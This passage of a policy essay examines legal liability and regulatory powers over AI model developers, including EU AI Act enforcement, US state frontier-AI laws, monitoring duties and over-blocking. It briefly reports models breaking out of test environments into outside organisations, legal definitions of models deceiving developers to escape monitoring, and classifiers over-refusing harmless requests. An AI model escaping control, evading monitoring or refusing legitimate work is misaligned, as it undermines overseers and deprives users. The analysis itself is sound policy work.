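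The 2026 cases over violence concern ChatGPT, which OpenAI both develops and sells to the public, so no separate application builder is involved. A woman whose husband died in the Florida State University shooting says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI also raises a First Amendment defence, which she disputes, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Another suit, described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, alleges that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then produced a "personalized plan" for killing him.

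These are allegations and legal arguments, and the Florida court has to decide whether OpenAI had any legal duty to the victims before it considers whether OpenAI was careless. If a similar conversation took place in a builder's application, the claimant would also have to work out whose choices mattered. The builder might have written an instruction that encouraged the user, or the model might have failed to follow a good one.

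Since January 2026, California law has barred a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that it took reasonable care or that another company was at fault.

### Who pays under the contract

The developer and the builder can agree who bears the cost, whatever a court decides. The recruitment firm, for example, has promised to cover claims that third parties bring against OpenAI over the firm's tool. Orrick recommends that developers also require customers to reimburse them for regulatory fines caused by the customers' breaches, although courts in some countries may refuse to enforce such a term.

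A builder's promise to reimburse the developer does not bind an injured patient, because under the Product Liability Directive a company cannot use a contract to escape its liability to the patient. But if the developer pays the patient and then recovers the money from the builder, the builder bears the whole loss, as long as it can afford to.

In the worked example, this would remove the developer's financial reason to spend 100 on its model. The builder would take its own precautions, and the total cost would be 750 instead of 430. The builder would be willing to pay the developer 100 to prevent a further loss of 420, but a small customer can hardly negotiate changes to a model that thousands of others use, or check that the developer made them. Developers spend heavily on safety despite these contracts, partly because they sell their own products and have reputations to protect. Those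 motives are weaker when nobody traces a harm, such as an unfair rejection, back to the model.

Large application builders may be able to bargain for better terms. A regulator could help small builders by limiting how much of the loss from a defective model a developer may pass on to them. Builders would still pay for harm caused by their own instructions and design, which they control.

Consumers have even less bargaining power. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. Because the Product Liability Directive does not cover lost money, a customer in a similar position in the EU would have to rely on contract law, consumer law or banking law.

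### Does monitoring increase liability?

A developer that reads its customers' traffic learns things that a claimant can later use against it. OpenAI's main argument in the Florida case, that it could not have known the gunman's plans, is much harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, where its staff had already reviewed and banned the shooter's first account. A company's lawyers might therefore conclude that not monitoring traffic is safer.

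Monitoring can reduce harm and increase liability at the same time. As an invented example, suppose that without monitoring, a developer's model contributes to ten injuries a year, and each victim has a 10% chance of winning a claim. Monitoring prevents six of the injuries, but the logs raise the other four victims' chance of winning to 40%. The developer now loses an average of 1.6 cases a year instead of one, although fewer people are hurt. Logs can also help a developer, and OpenAI hopes its count of ChatGPT's refusals will do so in the Tumbler Ridge cases.

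Negligence law partly addresses this problem, because courts can consider what a company should have known as well as what it knew. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for failing to carry radios that would have warned them of a storm, even though most tugs had none. By the same reasoning, a developer could be negligent for failing to use affordable monitoring. In the example, if a third of the ten victims could win by showing that the developer should have monitored use, a developer that didn't would lose more than three cases a year, and monitoring would become the cheaper choice.

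A court is more likely to take this view of a developer with direct access to the traffic than of one whose model runs on Amazon's servers. The court would also have to weigh customers' legitimate reasons for demanding privacy.

Legislators have dealt with a similar problem before. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory post because it screened messages, whereas a rival that did no screening had escaped liability four years earlier. Congress reversed this the next year, so that online services could moderate what their users posted without becoming liable for it. That law may not protect a company whose own model writes the text. A new rule could stop claimants from relying on monitoring alone to hold a developer liable, while leaving the developer liable if it found a serious danger and did nothing.

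The EU's product liability rules depend less on what a company knew, because the claimant does not have to prove fault. If a product lacks logging required by a safety law that aims to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, the court also presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

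## Powers a regulator would need to make the developer primarily responsible

The law gives the party with primary responsibility the main safety duties and pursues it first when those duties are not met. EU law will make the recruitment firm primarily responsible for the CV-screening tool, but a legislature could choose the model's developer instead. Developers now decide for themselves how much traffic to monitor, and some cannot read requests that arrive through Amazon's cloud. A regulator would therefore need powers to get developers the information they lack, and to check and punish them.

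### Naming the developer and limiting its contracts

When a product built on an API harms someone, the product's builder and the model's developer can blame each other. A statute could prevent this dispute by making the developer responsible for certain harms, whichever customer's product causes them. California, New York and Illinois already do this for a narrow set of catastrophic risks. Their laws put duties on "frontier developers", companies that train models with very large amounts of computing, but not on the application builders that buy access.

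Deciding which harms the developer should be responsible for is difficult, because a developer can refuse to help with a nerve agent but cannot see whether a hiring manager read the rejected CVs. A workable rule might cover misuse that the developer found, or would have found with reasonable monitoring. To decide what counts as reasonable, the regulator would need to know what the best developers achieve.

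The law would also have to limit which costs developers can pass on by contract. Otherwise the developer would be legally responsible, but the recruitment firm would still pay because it had promised to cover outsiders' claims. A legislature could void terms that pass on regulatory fines or the cost of defects in the model. The regulator would have to check developers' standard contracts for other terms with the same effect, such as compulsory insurance.

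A bill in the Illinois General Assembly, separate from the law the state enacted in July, would do nearly the opposite. It would free a developer from liability for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it meets conditions that include publishing a safety protocol.

### Monitoring duties

Anthropic began storing all traffic to its strongest models in June 2026 and had relaxed the rule for some large customers by the autumn. A legal minimum for storage would make it harder for customers to get looser terms by threatening to switch developers, because every developer would have to keep the same records. The legal requirement would need to specify which models it covers, what developers must store and for how long. In the EU, it would also have to state the purpose of storage precisely enough to satisfy data protection law.

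The regulator would have to measure the results of monitoring, for example by sending harmful test requests from undisclosed accounts. A developer could easily meet a duty simply to "monitor" with a weak classifier whose flags nobody reads. Measuring results takes skilled testers and a steady supply of new attacks.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks that come from the models' use. The Act does not expressly require developers to monitor their customers, but assessing and reducing these risks is hard to do without looking at use. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, seems to agree. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said in October that the Office had asked companies about "monitoring how models are used", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

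### Incident reports

Developers now choose which misuse they disclose. A regulator that received reports from all of them could reconstruct attacks that used several companies' models. It would need a definition of "incident" that builders and developers can apply, and enough staff to sort serious reports from trivial ones.

The US states have defined incidents very narrowly. A text of SB 315, the enacted Illinois law, published by the Illinois General Assembly covers:

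- death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

California's law uses much the same list. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

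Most of the misuse that developers have reported this year would fall outside these definitions. The Tumbler Ridge shooter killed eight people, and no model escaped anyone's control. The Russian espionage operation that used Claude against more than 20 organisations apparently injured nobody. The clause on cyberattacks may also not cover a criminal who closely directs a model's agents, because a human is overseeing the agents.

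California's legislators narrowed the law through amendments that limited some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm, according to the Legislature's analysis of the bill. This reduces the number of reports, but officials may not hear about near misses. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident is broader and can include a single death, though only developers of systemic-risk models have to report.

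### Obtaining information and testing the model

A regulator that relies on a developer's own account of incidents will often learn of them late. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that, after OpenAI's models broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the MEP Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to hand over its documentation and any other information needed to assess its compliance with the Act. This presumably includes records of misuse where they bear on a legal duty. If the information is not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also use this power to investigate systemic risks.

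Under its procedural rules of July 2026, *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, the Commission can ask for the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It can also ask to inspect and change the system's state while testing it, and can have as much access as the developer's own employees. It can make the developer switch off any logging that would record the tests. Otherwise the developer could learn which requests the Commission used and train its model to handle those particular requests well.

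A regulator needs enough capable staff to use these powers effectively. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 people at the office worked on AI safety before enforcement began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which Pour Demain and others warned that the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results.

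The recruitment firm and the employers hold the evidence of what employers did with the scores, and a different regulator supervises them. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Office supervises AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, while national authorities handle most others. The Office therefore supervises ChatGPT, and a national authority supervises the recruitment tool. 高 reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission who their point of contact was, although the deadline was the previous August. A case about discriminatory scores could need both regulators, and the national one may be barely functioning.

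### Reaching clouds and resellers

Articles 91 and 92 are addressed to the model's provider, which for Claude is Anthropic. If the AI Office asked Anthropic for the requests that a suspected attacker sent through Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic could truthfully reply that AWS has them. The right to inspect hosting infrastructure does not obviously solve this, because Anthropic cannot give officials access to AWS's accounts.

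The simplest remedy is to let the regulator demand records from whichever company holds the traffic. The regulator would also need to match accounts across companies, which it could do without pooling customers' text by having each company scramble payment details in the same way and comparing the resulting codes. Resellers would have to attach a stable code for each customer, which OpenAI currently recommends but does not require. None of this is technically difficult, but it would bring many more companies under supervision, including small ones that do little more than forward requests.

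### Requiring identity checks

Voluntary identity checks have not kept out networks with tens of thousands of fake accounts. A developer that asks everyone for a passport also risks losing customers to a competitor that doesn't. A law could remove that disadvantage by requiring every developer to run the same know-your-customer checks.

The US government has tried something similar for rented computing. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report any that trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the rule when the administration changed a year later. The proposal would have covered customers who rented chips to train a model. Buying answers from someone else's model through an API is a different service, so a rule for it would need its own definition of a customer.

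A rule requiring identity checks would also need a threshold. If only customers who spend over $1,000 a month had to prove their identity, a network of 25,000 accounts, the number Anthropic attributed to Alibaba's campaign, could spend almost $25 million a month without an identity check. A threshold based on what the customer wants to do works better for dangerous capabilities, and developers already use one for cybersecurity and biology. The regulator would have to approve the checks, inspect how companies protect identity documents, and make sure that people without a passport have another way to qualify.

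### Ordering a restriction or withdrawal

Some dangers require faster action than a fine. Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These are formally "requests", but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. If a developer in talks with the AI Office offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

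The July rules also let the Commission act faster when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. After a preliminary finding that the developer broke the law, the Commission can order interim measures, which can include keeping the model off the market.

A developer that hosts the model can obey such an order within hours, but every application built on the model would then stop too. The recruitment firm's customers would lose their tool because of a flaw in, say, how the model handles virology. A good regulator would therefore start with a narrower order, such as switching off one capability or suspending access for unverified customers. The regulator needs engineers who understand the service to write such an order and check that the developer has complied.

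### Fines large enough to matter

Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches. These include withholding information, giving misleading answers and refusing access to the model. Before any fine, the developer has at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings.

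A fine deters a company only if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer saves €20 million a year by neglecting its monitoring and has a one in ten chance of being caught. The fine would have to be more than €200 million. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, which would be enough. For a developer with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum is €30 million, which would deter it only if the chance of being caught rose above two in three. More inspections would therefore deter smaller companies more effectively than stern warnings from Brussels.

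The American maximum penalties are far lower. California's is $1 million, according to BillTrack50, after legislators cut it from $10 million. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about ten minutes. The penalty may still hurt the company's reputation, and the state can impose it for each violation.

### Four existing laws compared

The three state laws share a template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Their most extensive duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents.

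| Law | In force | Incident reports | Outside check | Maximum penalty | Misuse by customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 to 93 and 101 | Enforceable since August 2026 | Serious incidents, for systemic-risk models | AI Office can demand information and test models | 3% of turnover or €15 million; can also lose access to the market | Large-scale harm from systemic-risk models; mostly paperwork for other models |
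| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Within 15 days | No compulsory audit | $1 million per violation | Only catastrophic risks |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Within 72 hours | No compulsory audit | $1 million for a first violation | Only catastrophic risks |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | Within 72 hours, or 24 if danger is imminent | Annual independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million | Only catastrophic risks |

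The EU's powers are the strongest, but they do not apply to every model yet. For models on the market before August 2025, full enforcement starts only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The Commission's list of systemic risks includes weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. A customer's misuse matters under these rules if it contributes to harm on a systemic scale. One employer rejecting applicants without human review does not cause harm on that scale, and will fall under the rules for high-risk systems instead.

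Illinois comes closest among the states to regulating usage policies. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a developer must publish a model's intended uses and "generally applicable restrictions" before deploying it. This requirement doesn't set a standard for enforcing those restrictions against customers.

Published promises can still have legal force. California can penalise a large developer for failing to follow its own safety framework, so a company whose framework promises monitoring for weapons misuse has to carry it out. This also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that regulation should start with compulsory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The argument is reasonable for testing methods, which may be out of date in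 months, but weaker for duties such as keeping records and answering a regulator's questions, which hardly depend on the technology.

Illinois alone requires an independent auditor to check compliance every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, so an injured person cannot sue under it. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the state's emergency management agency can designate federal requirements that are at least as strict as the state's, and that a developer that meets them will satisfy the matching state duties.

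Much of what the states collect will stay secret. Under California's *SB 53*, the state's public records law does not cover incident reports or assessments of risk from a developer's internal use of its models. Secrecy encourages frank reporting, but it could also keep one state from learning what another knows. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that states exchange reports confidentially over a platform that financial regulators already use.

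### How the AI Office has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. The Commission announced on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies, mostly about safety and copyright (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

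Ten days later a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a possible recall in connection with particular incidents. Regnier said a recall would be for extreme cases.

The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. According to Uuk, the Commission asked further questions in November about how many incidents there had been, how they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

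According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies by early December and could open them that month or in January. Officially, it was still assessing the companies' replies.

The legal basis is uncertain, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the dispute over whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. If the Commission loses on that point, its power over ordinary API traffic will remain largely untested, because neither incident involved a customer. A case about a developer that ignored thousands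 of suspicious accounts would test that power much better.

The Office has opened a complaints channel for companies that build on general-purpose models. The recruitment firm could use it if its developer refused to supply the documentation the Act requires. For now, the channel may help small builders more than the threat of a recall, because they rarely have the bargaining power to get the documents on their own.

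The state laws have had less time to show results, and New York's and Illinois's have not taken effect. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of California's SB 53, reports that state officials still have to settle basic matters such as how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. The study describes the law as letting companies design their own safety practices while giving the state means to check them. It concludes that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

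### Proposals in Washington

In June 2026 Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act. The bill would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The department would have to pass the most serious reports to congressional leaders within 48 hours. It would also decide which models the law covers and set the reporting thresholds after consulting developers and other experts. Those thresholds would determine whether the bill covers customers' misuse or, like the state laws, only catastrophes.

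Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a stronger regulator in September. Their bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). A violation that lasted a year could cost about $91 million. Daily penalties suit a duty such as monitoring because the total grows until the company complies.

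Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which Politico reported on in October. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), the bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to suspend a model's release or use. The department would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage.

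Independent evaluators registered with the department would look for such risks and report them within 72 hours of finishing an assessment, which might be weeks after the first sign of danger. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that wants to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient, so it would be safer for the department to assign evaluators and collect the fees.

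Requiring a judge's approval protects developers from arbitrary orders, and Anthropic has good reason to want that after its treatment by the Pentagon. The draft would also stop other federal agencies from suspending a model under this framework, and it would override some state rules on disclosure, incident reports and outside evaluation. Congress would have to weigh a new emergency power against losing some of the only reporting duties now in force. The draft's thresholds would exclude most customer misuse.

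Any bill that has not passed by early January lapses with the current Congress. The Democrats, who won both chambers in November, will then decide which proposals to take up again.

### Surveillance and over-blocking

The most serious objection to these powers is that developers would have to read their customers' conversations on the state's behalf. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, crimes and political views, and a tax office or an immigration agency could later want logs that were collected to catch bioweapons makers. In the United States, a court may treat a company that searches private messages on government orders as an agent of the government, bound by the constitutional limits on searches. This is one reason US law does not require companies to search for child sexual abuse material.

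A legislature can reduce the danger by limiting compulsory monitoring to a few grave harms and to the most capable models. Automated systems could do the first check, customers could hold the encrypted text, and the law could require police to get a warrant to learn who wrote it. The regulator could test how well the system works by sending fake requests, without opening any real conversations. These limits would let some misuse through, but for most of the uses that developers forbid, reading everyone's traffic would do more harm than the occasional breach.

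A developer that pays for harm but earns little from each answer also has a strong reason to refuse too much. Suppose an answer about laboratory methods earns the developer one cent and is worth €2 to the customer. One such answer in 100,000 contributes to harm that costs the developer €50,000, or 50 cents per answer. The developer would refuse all such answers, although each is worth four times as much to the customer as the average harm it causes. In theory the developer could raise its price to cover the risk, but API prices depend on the amount of text, not its subject.

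Something like this happened after the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5, when Anthropic's new classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests.

The problem is less severe if the law penalises careless monitoring instead of every harm that gets through. Regulators could also require developers to measure wrongful refusals, publish the rate for each field and run a real appeals process. A developer would then have to explain blocking most virologists as well as letting through weapons requests.

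### Large firms and careless builders

Compliance costs take up a larger share of a small developer's revenue. A monitoring team that costs $10 million a year would use 0.02% of a developer's revenue if it earns $50 billion a year, and 10% if it earns $100 million. The largest developers might welcome strict rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

The states respond by exempting developers with less than $500 million in revenue from the heavier duties. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. California's legislators warned in their findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need more legislation. A threshold based on what a model can do would be more accurate, but someone would have to test the model first. Governments could lower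 the cost for small developers by funding shared classifiers and identity checks.

If the developer is always held responsible, an application builder such as the recruitment firm has less reason to train its customers or design its tool to make managers read the CVs. Maria Basso of the World Economic Forum said that no single party can carry the responsibility, and that it should be shared by the organisations that provide the final application and the companies behind the underlying technology, while governments supervise.

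Primary responsibility need not be exclusive, because a builder's precautions can still be worth their cost after the developer has taken its own. A law can therefore make the developer answer first for model defects and monitoring failures, and leave the builder and the employer responsible for instructions, cut-offs and human review. The developer should also be able to recover its losses from a builder that lied about its product. Otherwise honest builders would pay for dishonest ones through higher prices.

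### The contrast with open weights

All these duties assume that the developer can still monitor or restrict use of its model after release. If the law required only hosted developers to monitor, report and check identities, a company could avoid most of the compliance costs by publishing its weights. Customers who disliked the checks could also move to an open-weight model. The rules would then burden the developers with the most control over use and push customers towards models that nobody monitors.

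Holding open-weight developers to the same duties would not work either. A recall under Article 93, for instance, could remove the files from a developer's website but not from other people's computers. Making these developers liable for everything that strangers did with their models would amount to a ban on open release, and researchers and small companies would lose its benefits.

A fairer rule would set the same risk limit for hosted and open-weight models and let developers meet it in different ways. A hosted model with dangerous biological capabilities could pass because its developer uses classifiers, keeps logs and vets customers. A developer that wanted to publish a model's weights would have to show that the model stayed below the limit even after someone had trained it to cause harm. OpenAI ran this kind of test before it released gpt-oss. Cloud companies that host open-weight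 models could check customers' identities and do some monitoring, but people who run the models on their own machines would still avoid both.

This rule would hardly affect the CV-screening tool, because the recruitment firm could switch to a modest open-weight model. A regulator that wants a person to read the rejected CVs will achieve more by inspecting the firm and the employers, whose duties stay the same whichever model they use.
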